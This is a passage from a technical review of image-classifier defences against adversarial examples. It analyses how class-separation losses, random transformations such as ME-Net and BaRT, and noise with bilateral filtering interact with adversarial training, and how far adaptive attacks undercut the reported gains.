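| Adversarial training, MMC | 83.3% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 60.9% |

The four-cell test lacks the projection alone. With $R_B$ for that cell, the interaction under the 50-step untargeted attack at 300 directions is

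$$I = 29.2 - 9.2 - R_B + 3.8 = 23.8 - R_B$$

The pair is supralinear if projection alone ($R_B$) gives less than 23.8%, and no better than projection alone if $R_B$ is 29.2% or more. $R_B$ is probably low, because the Carlini-Wagner attack could fool networks that used projection alone with an average change of about 0.3, less than half of what TRADES required. On the reported figures, the interaction is therefore probably positive. However, two cells near zero would inflate it, and no cell combines MMC with the noise that was meant to turn the boundary.

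### Whether the attack was strong enough

Li and colleagues ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one. MMC's logits are negative distances to the class centers, so this loss fits the nearest-center rule better than cross-entropy does. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* left readers to test, as an exercise, whether PGD with this loss could bring MMC's accuracy towards zero. In Li and colleagues' test, this attack left 9.2% accuracy, whereas targeting each wrong center in turn leaves under 0.5%.

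Several results suggest that the attack also missed many adversarial examples for the pair. Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps lowered the accuracy of MMC with 300 directions by 14.7 points, compared with 1.6 for adversarial training with cross-entropy, so the attack may not have converged. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255 still left the pair with 24.7% accuracy under the targeted attack, while the adversarially trained network fell from 66.6% to 1.0%. Under L2 attacks, tripling the budget from 1 to 3, which is six times the usual budget, lowered the pair's accuracy only from 28.8% to 19.7%.

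Li and colleagues noticed that the combination did especially well against ten-step L2 attacks and suggested that their theory suits that norm. A simpler explanation is that the attacks were short. At an L2 budget of 2, MMC with 500 directions scored 49.9% under ten targeted steps, compared with 46.1% for adversarially trained MMC. Under 50 steps, it scored 30.8%, compared with 38.9% for adversarially trained MMC.

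Some of the gain could still be real. Pang and colleagues found that fooling MMC alone took an average L2 change of 0.17. If projection increased this as much as it did for DenseNet with cross-entropy, fooling the combination would take about 0.48, which is still less than for adversarial training but no longer negligible. An attack on the projected network that aimed at each center in turn would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one.

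### Triplet loss with three other preprocessors

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) added a triplet loss to three defences that change the image at test time. The anchor is an attacked image, the positive is its clean version, and the negative comes from another class.

On CIFAR-10, adding the triplet loss to a network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training raised its accuracy under iterated attacks from 79.1% to 86.6%. The test was far too easy, because an undefended network kept 50.5% accuracy under the same type of attack, whereas PGD at the usual budget reduces accuracy to almost zero. BPDA had already reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 30%.

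Random resizing and padding on ImageNet gave less consistent results. In the harder of two attack settings, the attacker optimises over many resizing patterns at once. In this setting, the triplet loss reduced errors under the Carlini-Wagner attack on all four networks tested, but increased them under DeepFool on three of the four, in one case from 30.6% to 41.6%.

The third preprocessor, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with a similar one that a generative network can produce. Its MNIST results come closest to a full comparison of no defence, each defence alone, and both together. For one network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 3.2% with no defence, 29.3% with triplet loss and adversarial training, 91.6% with Defense-GAN, and 95.3% with Defense-GAN and triplet loss. The interaction is −22.4 points, but it had to be negative because additive gains would have required 117.7% accuracy.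 The training also differs between conditions, because only the result for training-time defence alone includes full adversarial training.

Li, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks had already broken defences of all three types. They did not test their combinations against such attacks, so the gains are evidence only that triplet loss helps against attackers who have not adapted to the preprocessor.

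### Face recognition and averaged noise

Face recognition networks offer indirect evidence, since many are trained with class-separation losses. FaceNet uses triplet loss, and ArcFace uses an angular margin, much like hypersphere embedding. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tested several preprocessors in front of such networks, attacking 1,000 face images with ten steps of targeted PGD at 4/255. JPEG compression raised the defence's success rate from 0% to 17.3% for ArcFace and from 0.3% to 84.1% for FaceNet. A learned purifier raised it to 86.8% for ArcFace and 97.8% for FaceNet.

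In these figures, the defence succeeds if the face no longer matches the attacker's target, even if the face is so damaged that it matches nobody. *FaceGuard* (2020) uses a stricter measure, whether the face still matches its owner. Its purifier raised the rate at which ArcFace matched faces to their owners from 34.27% to 77.46%, at a threshold that lets through 0.1% of impostors. Neither comparison includes a matching network trained with plain cross-entropy, so the contribution of the separation loss is unknown.

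Adding noise at test time can provide a guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the system averages a network's output over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) applies this to features. If the features have length at most 1, their average can move by at most

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

per unit of L2 change in the image. This limits the amplification that class-separation losses leave free. With σ = 0.25, $L$ is about 3.2, so averaged features that lie 0.5 from the boundary are safe from any change below 0.16. The separation has to survive the noise, though, and estimating the average accurately takes many passes through the network.

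*RUSH* (2022) combines smoothing with contrastive pre-training and reports 77.8% accuracy under PGD and 87.9% on clean images. The PGD figure measures accuracy under a specific attack, so it does not guarantee robustness. For a randomised system, it also depends heavily on whether the attacker averages gradients over the noise.

No published experiment appears to combine center loss, prototype conformity loss or MMC with JPEG compression, denoising, feature squeezing or quantisation at test time and then attack the whole system adaptively.

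### Smaller changes or displaced images

An experiment combining class separation with preprocessing would need to distinguish two effects. Preprocessing may shrink the adversarial change before it reaches the separated features, which would help the defence. It may also move clean images out of the tight clusters created by the loss, because the network was not trained on processed images, and this would reduce the margin.

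In an MMC network with ten classes, features at the center of their class must move at least 7.45 to change the label. Suppose a clean image's features lie 0.5 from their center and an attack moves them by 10 towards another class. A filter that halves this movement to 5 should keep the label correct, since the features end up at most 5.5 from the center. But if the filter also shifts the clean image's features to 4 from the center in the same direction as the attack, they end up 9 away and the attack succeeds. Measuring clean accuracy would not reveal the problem, because features 4 from the center still get the correct label.

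Projecting test images onto the first 300 PCA directions can make a network both harder to attack and less accurate on clean images, for the same reason. An ordinary DenseNet has 96% of its gradient outside those directions. The projection would remove most of the attacker's influence on the network, but also the fine detail that the network uses to recognise clean images.

The limited evidence does not suggest that tight clusters are especially fragile. When Pang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to test images without retraining, accuracy fell by 40.9 points with cross-entropy, 37.4 with center loss and 23.4 with MMC. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch by projecting only the training images. With 300 directions, clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points with MMC and by 4.7 to 5.8 with cross-entropy. Compression and blur distort images differently from noise, so they could still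 affect the clusters more.

### Retraining on processed images

The control is to train two more networks on preprocessed images, one with cross-entropy and one with the separation loss, and to test both with the same preprocessor. The separation loss then forms its class centers around processed images. If combining the separation loss with the preprocessor works badly without this retraining but well with it, the likely cause is a mismatch between the processed images' features and the centers learned from unprocessed images. Measuring how far the preprocessor moves clean features from their centers, and how far an attack then moves them, would test this directly.

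Retraining is already common for preprocessing defences. Guo and colleagues found their transformations most effective when the network had been trained on transformed images. *Shield* (2018) compresses each 8 × 8 block of an image at a randomly chosen JPEG quality. Because compression changes the network's input, *Shield* also retrains, or "vaccinates", the network with compressed images.

Retraining cannot restore detail that the preprocessor removes. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that stronger JPEG compression defends better but loses more features of clean images. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues used the same preprocessing in training and testing, and clean accuracy still fell from 74.5% to 67.9%.

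An attack on a classifier retrained on preprocessed images also has to account for the preprocessor. One MNIST defence compressed images with a Fourier-type transform and trained its classifier on the compressed images. When Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the compression, their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

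## Random image transformations combined with adversarial training

When the preprocessing is random, the classifier has to learn during retraining to recognise many altered versions of each image. Several defences add adversarial training, and their designers reported that the combination was more robust than adversarial training alone. Under stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, however, the combinations ranged from about 18 percentage points worse than adversarial training alone to one point better.

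### Deleting pixels and rebuilding the picture

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes random pixels from each picture, rebuilds the picture from the remaining pixels, and trains the classifier on the results. "ME" stands for matrix estimation, which fills in a table of numbers from incomplete and noisy entries. Recommendation systems use it to predict ratings customers have not given.

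The gaps can only be filled if the matrix has some overall structure, such as low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. Suppose a small patch of a picture has these colour values:

$$\begin{pmatrix}60 & 30\\ 40 & 20\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is two thirds of the first, so the rank is one. An attacker raises the 20 to 28. ME-Net keeps each value with probability $p$ and sets the others to zero. If it zeroes the altered value, the only replacement that gives rank one is 40 × 30/60 = 20, which is the original value, so the attacker's change is removed.

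Real pictures do not have rank one, so the algorithm cannot solve for the missing value directly. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, and its singular values measure how strong each pattern is. Yang and colleagues mainly used nuclear norm minimisation, which looks for the matrix that fits the remaining pixels and has the smallest sum of singular values. For the patch, the sum is 84.9 with 12 in the gap, 80.6 with 20 and 88.6 with 28, so this method also fills the gap with 20. A faster method, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), splits the masked matrix into its patterns and discards the weak ones.

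Yang and colleagues expected this to work because random deletion should break up the delicate, local structure of adversarial changes, while the shape of a cat extends across the picture and should survive. They placed each picture's three colour channels side by side in a 32 × 96 matrix. For 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five of the 32 possible patterns captured at least 90% of the energy, the sum of the squared values.

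An attack on the same patch can also survive. If the mask deletes the 30 and keeps the altered 28, a rank-one reconstruction fills the gap with 60 × 28/40 = 42, so the attack spreads to a second pixel. An attacker can also choose a change that itself has low rank. For example, making the whole patch 5% brighter leaves its rank at one, so the reconstruction reproduces the change.

For training, Yang and colleagues made ten masked and reconstructed versions of each image, with $p$ ranging from 0.4 to 0.6 in their most robust networks. At test time, they drew one mask with the average $p$. When they added adversarial training, they drew a new mask at every PGD step and used BPDA to pass the gradient through the reconstruction.

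### Reported and retested accuracy

Yang and colleagues attacked their networks with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, using BPDA where needed. Croce and Hein later ran their version of AutoAttack for random defences.

| Network | Clean, reported | Under attack, reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 89.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.0% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Adversarial training alone, ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 45.0% | not tested |
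| Adversarial training alone, Mądry and colleagues' wide network | 87.3% | 46.8% | 44.04% |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable. The ME-Net figures in the table are for a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than Mądry and colleagues' network. Croce and Hein also tested ME-Net on only 1,000 pictures because it is slow, whereas they tested Mądry and colleagues' network on all 10,000. Neither difference explains a gap of nearly 18 points. The sampling error with 1,000 pictures is about 1.4 points, and the ResNet-18 that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained with ordinary adversarial training kept 48.20% accuracy under AutoAttack.

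With an undefended baseline of 0%, the interaction is −33.0 points on the reported ResNet-18 figures and about −36 on the AutoAttack figures, if we use Mądry and colleagues' network in place of the missing ResNet-18. Although the interactions are similar, the defences are only partly redundant on the reported figures, where the pair is 7.8 points better than adversarial training alone, but they conflict on the AutoAttack figures.

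Yang and colleagues reported an even larger gain on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where ME-Net with adversarial training kept 69.4% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training alone. They attributed the larger gain to the images' very low rank. The AutoAttack tests of ME-Net covered only CIFAR-10.

### What the original evaluation missed

Yang and colleagues tested ME-Net thoroughly by the standards of the time, but their attack computed each gradient from a single random mask. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and one mask often gives the wrong sign. Suppose the gradient for a pixel follows a Gaussian distribution across masks, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single mask then gives the wrong sign 37% of the time, while the average over 40 masks has the wrong sign less than 2% of the time.

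Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original attack on two USVT networks, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step. Averaging reduced accuracy from 35% to 15% for the network without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% for the one with it. The same type of ResNet-18 keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone.

The original evaluation included several other attacks, but none dealt with the randomness properly. Restarting PGD many times helps little if every run follows noisy gradients, and the two black-box attacks work poorly on random defences. Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, but both were weaker than plain BPDA. They left the adversarially trained network with 62.5% and 74.7% accuracy, while BPDA left it with 52.8%. An attacker who knows more about the defence should do better, so these results were a warning sign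 about the evaluation.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the features of attacked images and found that ME-Net kept the classes compact and well separated. The images came from a transfer attack that left accuracy at 91.8%, so the plots show only that a weak attack barely changed the features.

The weak attack was a bigger problem in training than in testing. PGD with one mask per step did not find the worst examples to train on, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is probably why the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way.

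They also found that USVT barely reconstructs CIFAR-10 pictures. Its output was almost identical to the masked picture, so the low-rank argument cannot explain the robustness of the USVT networks. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier directly, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinary network's accuracy drops to zero. Much of the full defence's 15% accuracy under attack therefore seems to come from training on masked pictures, with the random mask at test time adding little.

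### Mixing in other pictures

Mixup inference, a simpler method, blends the input with a randomly chosen picture $s$ from another class, $0.6x + 0.4s$, and averages the logits over 15 such blends. Blending reduces any adversarial change to 60% of its size. Its designers tested it on CIFAR-10 with a network trained using a variant of adversarial training. The network kept 42.5% accuracy by itself, and they reported about 57% for the combination under an adaptive attack.

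That attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient calculation, and their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9% after 50 steps. The remaining gain of 1.4 points might disappear with more steps.

### A barrage of transformations

Attackers can average over random masks because the masks all act similarly. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried to make such averaging much harder by combining many weak transformations. Their defence, BaRT, picks several transformations at random, gives each one random settings, and applies them in random order. The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise, colour changes and denoising.

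*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that choosing $k$ of $n$ transformations in order gives $n!/(n-k)!$ possible sequences, or about 6.4 million for 5 out of 25, before counting the random settings. Raff and colleagues hoped that no single perturbation would remain effective across so many combinations. NVIDIA reports that BaRT reached 57.1% top-5 accuracy under attack on ImageNet, 24 times as high as earlier defences. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

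Raff and colleagues did use an adaptive attack, combining EOT with BPDA. For BPDA, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and took gradients through the imitations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this choice in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it had 88.1% clean accuracy. These are the results of 40-step attacks at 16/255:

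| Source of the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Imitation networks | 52.3% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.5% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that treated the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks cannot imitate a crop that moves pixels much further across a picture 224 pixels wide. Errors also build up when an attack passes through several imitations in a row.

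Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They used only differentiable transformations, so that gradients were exact, and tuned how often and how strongly each one applied with an automatic search. The defence averaged the network's probabilities over many transformed copies of the image. Their attack averaged the logits over ten copies before computing the loss, whereas standard EOT averages the losses. It maximised the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. They also gave more weight to gradients passing through the network's skip connections, because those gradients vary less between transformations, and used an optimiser that smooths the steps over time.

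This defence's accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under standard EOT, 6.3% under the new attack, and 85.5% under AutoAttack with ten gradients averaged per step. AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop as soon as a picture fools the classifier once, which may happen only because of the random transformations drawn that time. Croce and Hein's figures for ME-Net come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to random defences, but they too are upper limits on ME-Net's true robustness.

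### Adding adversarial training to the barrage

Sitawarin and colleagues used their attack, shortened to 50 steps, to train the tuned defence adversarially. They report all four results needed for an interaction, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
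| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| Both | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |

Adding random transformations to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 28 on Imagenette. The interaction between the two defences is −33.9 points on CIFAR-10 and −34.7 on Imagenette. A baseline of zero does not explain the negative sign, because it tends to make a pair of defences look better than the sum of their separate effects.

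Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the failure on Imagenette to a weak training attack. Ten PGD steps are usually enough to train an ordinary network, but their attack on the random defence needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off. The clean accuracy also suggests that the training examples were too easy, because adversarial training alone lowered it by 17 points but hardly lowered it when added to the transformations. They thought that training with 1,000 steps might work but lacked the resources to test it.

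### Compression with noisy training

In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Gao (2021) replaced adversarial training with a method that needs much less computation. They compressed each training picture, added Gaussian noise, and fine-tuned the classifier on the result. Their modified JPEG compression converts each 8 × 8 block of pixels into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds them. They used rounding steps of 16 for frequencies that carry mostly picture content and 50 for those where adversarial changes are relatively strong.

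Rounding can remove a small change or enlarge it. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 rounds to 32. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 39, it still rounds to 32 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 41, it rounds to 48, so a change of 4 grows to 16.

Zhang and Gao fine-tuned networks at several compression levels and averaged the predictions of five. In a white-box test on ImageNet, this defence had 78% accuracy on clean images and 60% under BPDA. Standard JPEG and two other preprocessors had at most 2% under the same attack. Zhang and Gao argued that their defence did better because BPDA could hardly approximate five different compressors with one smooth function.

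An attacker can target all five compressors together. Each returns an image close to the original, so the attacker can run each one on the forward pass, replace it with the identity function on the backward pass, and add up the five gradients. This takes about five times as much computation. He et al. attacked their specialist ensemble in much the same way. Zhang and Gao report no such attack, so the 60% is weak evidence of how well the defence resists one.

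They also report that noisy training reached 42.2% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, close to the 43.5% reached by a fast form of adversarial training. That would be remarkable for a method that never searches for the worst-case perturbation, and it needs testing with stronger attacks.

### Randomness and invariance

Weak attacks explain why these defences looked better than they were. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), give a reason to expect little from them even when the attack is strong. A random transformation $t_\theta$ usually lowers clean accuracy, so designers train the classifier $F$ on transformed pictures. If this works perfectly, the classifier becomes invariant to the transformation:

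$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x$$

The transformation then has no effect on any answer, including the answer to an adversarial picture, so the attacker can ignore it.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the steps between no invariance and perfect invariance with a one-dimensional problem. Each input is a single number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The attacker can change $x$ by up to ε. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $s = \sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$.

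1. Without a defence, the best classifier answers with the sign of $x$. Of the numbers it classifies correctly, a share $\Phi(1-\epsilon)/\Phi(1)$ survives the attack.

2. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. The classifier has not adapted to the shift, so it makes more mistakes. The surviving share becomes

$$\frac{\Phi(-\epsilon/s)+\Phi((2-\epsilon)/s)}{\Phi(0)+\Phi(2/s)}$$

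3. Training on the transformed numbers moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1, which corrects for the shift. The surviving share is now $\Phi((1-\epsilon)/s)/\Phi(1/s)$.

4. The system takes a majority vote over many random draws. The remaining noise cancels out, and the classifier again answers with the sign of $x$, exactly as in the first step.

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these results:

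| Step | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive | Share of all numbers correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. This share rises when the defence is added and falls back as training and voting restore the clean accuracy, and they prove that this trade-off holds throughout their model. The last column uses the usual definition of robust accuracy, which counts every input, and on that measure the random shift never helps in this example. The shift raises the first measure only because the classifier now gets many fragile inputs wrong before any attack, which removes them from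 the count.

### The fine-tuning experiment

To test the trade-off on real images, Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to the inputs of a ResNet-34 Imagenette classifier. They attacked the system before, during and after fine-tuning on transformed images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and classified each image by majority vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When they used Gaussian noise instead of BaRT, targeted attacks almost never succeeded on a network that had not adapted to strong noise, but succeeded far more often after fine-tuning.

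The success rates count only pictures that the system classified correctly before the attack, so the untrained networks may look more robust than they were, as in the one-dimensional example. This does not affect the result after fine-tuning, because the system then classified nearly every clean picture correctly and the attack fooled it on nearly all of them.

Gao and colleagues also found that many random defences were not random enough to need EOT. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, 1,000 PGD steps with 30 gradients per step succeeded on every picture, and 1,000 smaller steps with one gradient per step still succeeded on 99%. Small steps average out the randomness over the attack. The evaluation of ME-Net used steps of 2/255, a quarter of the budget, which may be why even 1,000 of them did not average out its randomness.

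### What the trade-off means for combining stages

The trade-off complicates using retraining as a control, because retraining with a random preprocessor also teaches the network to ignore the randomness. A combined defence therefore needs one more test, which is to attack the retrained classifier without its preprocessor. If robust accuracy stays about the same, as it nearly did for ME-Net's USVT network, the robustness comes from the trained weights and the random step could be dropped at test time.

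If the network is perfectly invariant to the transformations, the preprocessor adds nothing to it. If that network is also as robust as one with ordinary adversarial training, the two defences are fully redundant. The trade-off alone does not explain why combinations did worse than adversarial training. They probably did worse because randomness made the training attack too weak. A stronger training attack might close that gap, but the trade-off gives no reason to expect a combination to do better than adversarial training alone.

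These arguments apply to attackers who know the distribution of the random choices. Randomness does make attacks harder for someone who can send only a limited number of queries. For white-box attackers, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) suggests instead choosing at random between independent ways of solving the task, such as different types of input. The system could then be accurate on each one without becoming invariant to the choice, provided that perturbations do not transfer between them.

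## Noise and bilateral filtering combined with adversarial training

Random masks and barrages of transformations mostly made adversarially trained classifiers less robust. Stalder and colleagues report that a simpler preprocessor, which adds Gaussian noise to the image and then smooths it with a bilateral filter, improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, it raised one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 64.40% to 70.9%, with the second figure measured under an attack that averages over the noise. The only independent reproduction used a smaller network, and its robust accuracy was only about one percentage point above Stalder and colleagues' baseline for that network.

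### A filter that keeps edges

The preprocessor first adds a separate random number to every colour value:

$$u(p) = x(p) + \xi(p), \qquad \xi(p) \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise has a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.032 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation σ is 0.18, or about 46 levels on the 0–255 colour scale. Attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

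An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which removes noise but also smears outlines. The bilateral filter gives less weight to neighbours whose colour differs from the pixel's own:

$$B(u)(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q\in\Omega} u(q)\; e^{-\|p-q\|^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-|u(p)-u(q)|^2/2\sigma_r^2}$$

Here Ω is a small window around the pixel $p$, and $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. The parameters $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with colour difference, respectively. Suppose a grey pixel at 0.50 has one neighbour at 0.52 and another at 0.90, across an edge. With $\sigma_r = 0.1$ and distance ignored, the weights are 1, 0.98 and 0.0003, so the pixel becomes 0.51, whereas a plain average would make it 0.64.

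Stalder and colleagues apply the filter many times in a row. On CIFAR-10, the first pass uses a 5 × 5 window and $\sigma_r = 0.1$, and later passes use a 3 × 3 window and $\sigma_r = 0.05$. They use the preprocessor in both training and testing, but with more passes in testing, typically 50 compared with 10 in training.

The defence adds the noise first so that the filter can remove some of it, which should help clean accuracy. The order barely affected clean accuracy (67.9% with noise first, 67.5% with the filter first), perhaps because the noise is so strong. It typically makes neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.25, and the filter treats a difference that large as an edge. Under attack, accuracy was 3 to 8 points higher with noise first.

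Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, had already combined bilateral filtering with adversarial training. They made the filter a trainable first layer so that attackers could differentiate through it. Stalder and colleagues added noise.

### Tunnels and balls

Stalder and colleagues give a geometric argument for combining noise with a filter. Within a distance $r$ of a picture, the network misclassifies some images that a person would classify correctly. These images fill a region of volume $V$. The researchers hold $V$ fixed and ask what shape of region would suit an attacker best.

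An ideal filter pulls an altered picture back towards the original. To survive that pull, the misclassified region has to reach close to the original, and the cheapest way to do so is a thin tunnel running inwards from the edge of the sphere. An attack can succeed if

$$V > r\,(1-\lambda)\,S$$

where λ is the smallest factor by which the filter shrinks a small change, and $S$ is the cross-section of the narrowest tunnel that the curvature of the decision boundary allows.

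Noise moves an adversarial image in a random direction. If the adversarial region around the image is a thin tunnel, almost any move takes the image out of it. A thick ball is much harder to leave, so the region that best withstands noise is a ball at the edge of the sphere, where the bilateral filter works best.

The gain from combining two defences is supralinear only if the pair stops attacks that would beat each defence alone. Otherwise, if a filter stopped 10% of attacks and noise stopped a different 20%, the pair would stop 30%, which is just the sum. Stalder and colleagues' analysis allows for a supralinear gain, because an attacker facing both defences needs both a tunnel and a ball. If each takes 6 units of volume, a region of 10 units has room for either but not both, so it can beat each defence alone but not the pair.

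A real bilateral filter changes natural images and doesn't shrink every deviation from them, so it violates both of the argument's assumptions. For example, it lets a uniform brightening through at full strength, as an ordinary blur does. Because an attacker can choose that direction, the condition has to use the largest shrinking factor, which is 1, and its right-hand side drops to zero.

The treatment of noise assumes that the misclassified region hardly extends beyond the sphere. If that were true, the noise would restore the correct label for nearly every attacked CIFAR-10 picture, because it moves a picture by an L2 distance of about $\sqrt{3072 \times 0.032} = 9.9$, while an 8-level budget allows at most 1.74. The analysis also keeps the decision boundary fixed, whereas the experiments retrain the network with the preprocessor in place. The analysis gives a reason to try the pair but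 does not estimate the gain.

### The ablation

Stalder and colleagues first trained a small network, EfficientNet-B0, without adversarial examples. The L∞ attacks use a budget of 0.03, and the L2 attack uses 0.51. The last row is the undefended accuracy plus the separate gains.

| Preprocessing | Clean | FGSM | APGD, L∞ | PGD with EOT | APGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
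| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| Additive prediction | 63.0% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.0% | 60.2% | 42.9% |

The pair beats the additive prediction under four of the five attacks. Under FGSM the interaction is +4.6 points.

Stalder and colleagues compare the gains only in percentage points, where combining the filter with noise gains more than the sum of their separate gains. Measured in odds, the combination gains less than the separate effects would predict. Under FGSM, the filter alone multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.1, and noise alone multiplies them by 8.1. Multiplying both factors together would raise the odds from 0.036 to 0.90, an accuracy of about 47%, but the combination reached 33.9%. It still beats noise alone on either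 scale.

The attacks were also weak. Both networks with noise were more accurate under ten steps of APGD than under the single step of FGSM, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of gradient masking. APGD computed each gradient from one draw of the noise. PGD with EOT was a much stronger attack, but it averaged only two draws per step, whereas Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 against ME-Net. The 18.9% is therefore an upper limit, and a stronger attack could change the interaction.

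Raising the number of filter passes from 10 to 50 at test time, without retraining, increased accuracy under PGD with EOT from 18.9% to 30.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. The extra passes may remove more of the adversarial change, but they also make the chain the attacker must differentiate five times as long, which could mask gradients. A fast form of adversarial training, with no preprocessor, reached 40.3% in the same test.

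### No supralinear gain on Imagenet10

On Imagenet10, which has ten ImageNet classes with 1,300 pictures each, the supralinear effect disappeared. Under PGD with EOT at 4/255, accuracy was 11.5% with no preprocessing, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with both. The gain from using both was 15.6 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and the 1-point difference between using both and using noise alone is within the reported variation of about 3 points.

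Stalder and colleagues suspect saturation, meaning that each method already captures most of the possible gain. But clean accuracy was 86.6%, which left plenty of room for improvement above 37.1%. Another possible explanation is the filter settings. They set $\sigma_r$ to 10 for the first pass, and if colours again run from 0 to 1, every neighbour gets nearly the same weight. That pass would then be a plain 5 × 5 blur, and the experiment would provide little evidence about filters that preserve edges.

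### Adding adversarial training

For the main experiments, Stalder and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with TRADES and synthetic images from a diffusion model. The first number in each network's name is its depth and the second is its width. "Randomised AutoAttack" is the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the noise.

| Network and training | Filter passes, training/test | Clean | AutoAttack | Randomised AutoAttack |
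|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | none | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| | 10/50 | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | none | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| | 10/50 | 87.70% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| | 20/80 | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | none | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| | 20/80 | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | none | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| | 20/100 | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

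Standard AutoAttack overstates the gains because it does not average over the noise. The gains are 2.9 to 9.0 points under the standard version, but only 1.6 to 6.5 points under the randomised version.

The preprocessor adds much less to the adversarially trained networks. Used alone on EfficientNet-B0, the 10/50 preprocessor added 30.6 points under PGD with EOT, but it added only 4.1 to the adversarially trained WRN-28-4. Nobody has tested a Wide ResNet with the preprocessor alone. If the gain there were similar, the interaction between the preprocessor and adversarial training would be about −26 points, making the two partly redundant. The supralinear effect applies only to the combination of noise and filtering.

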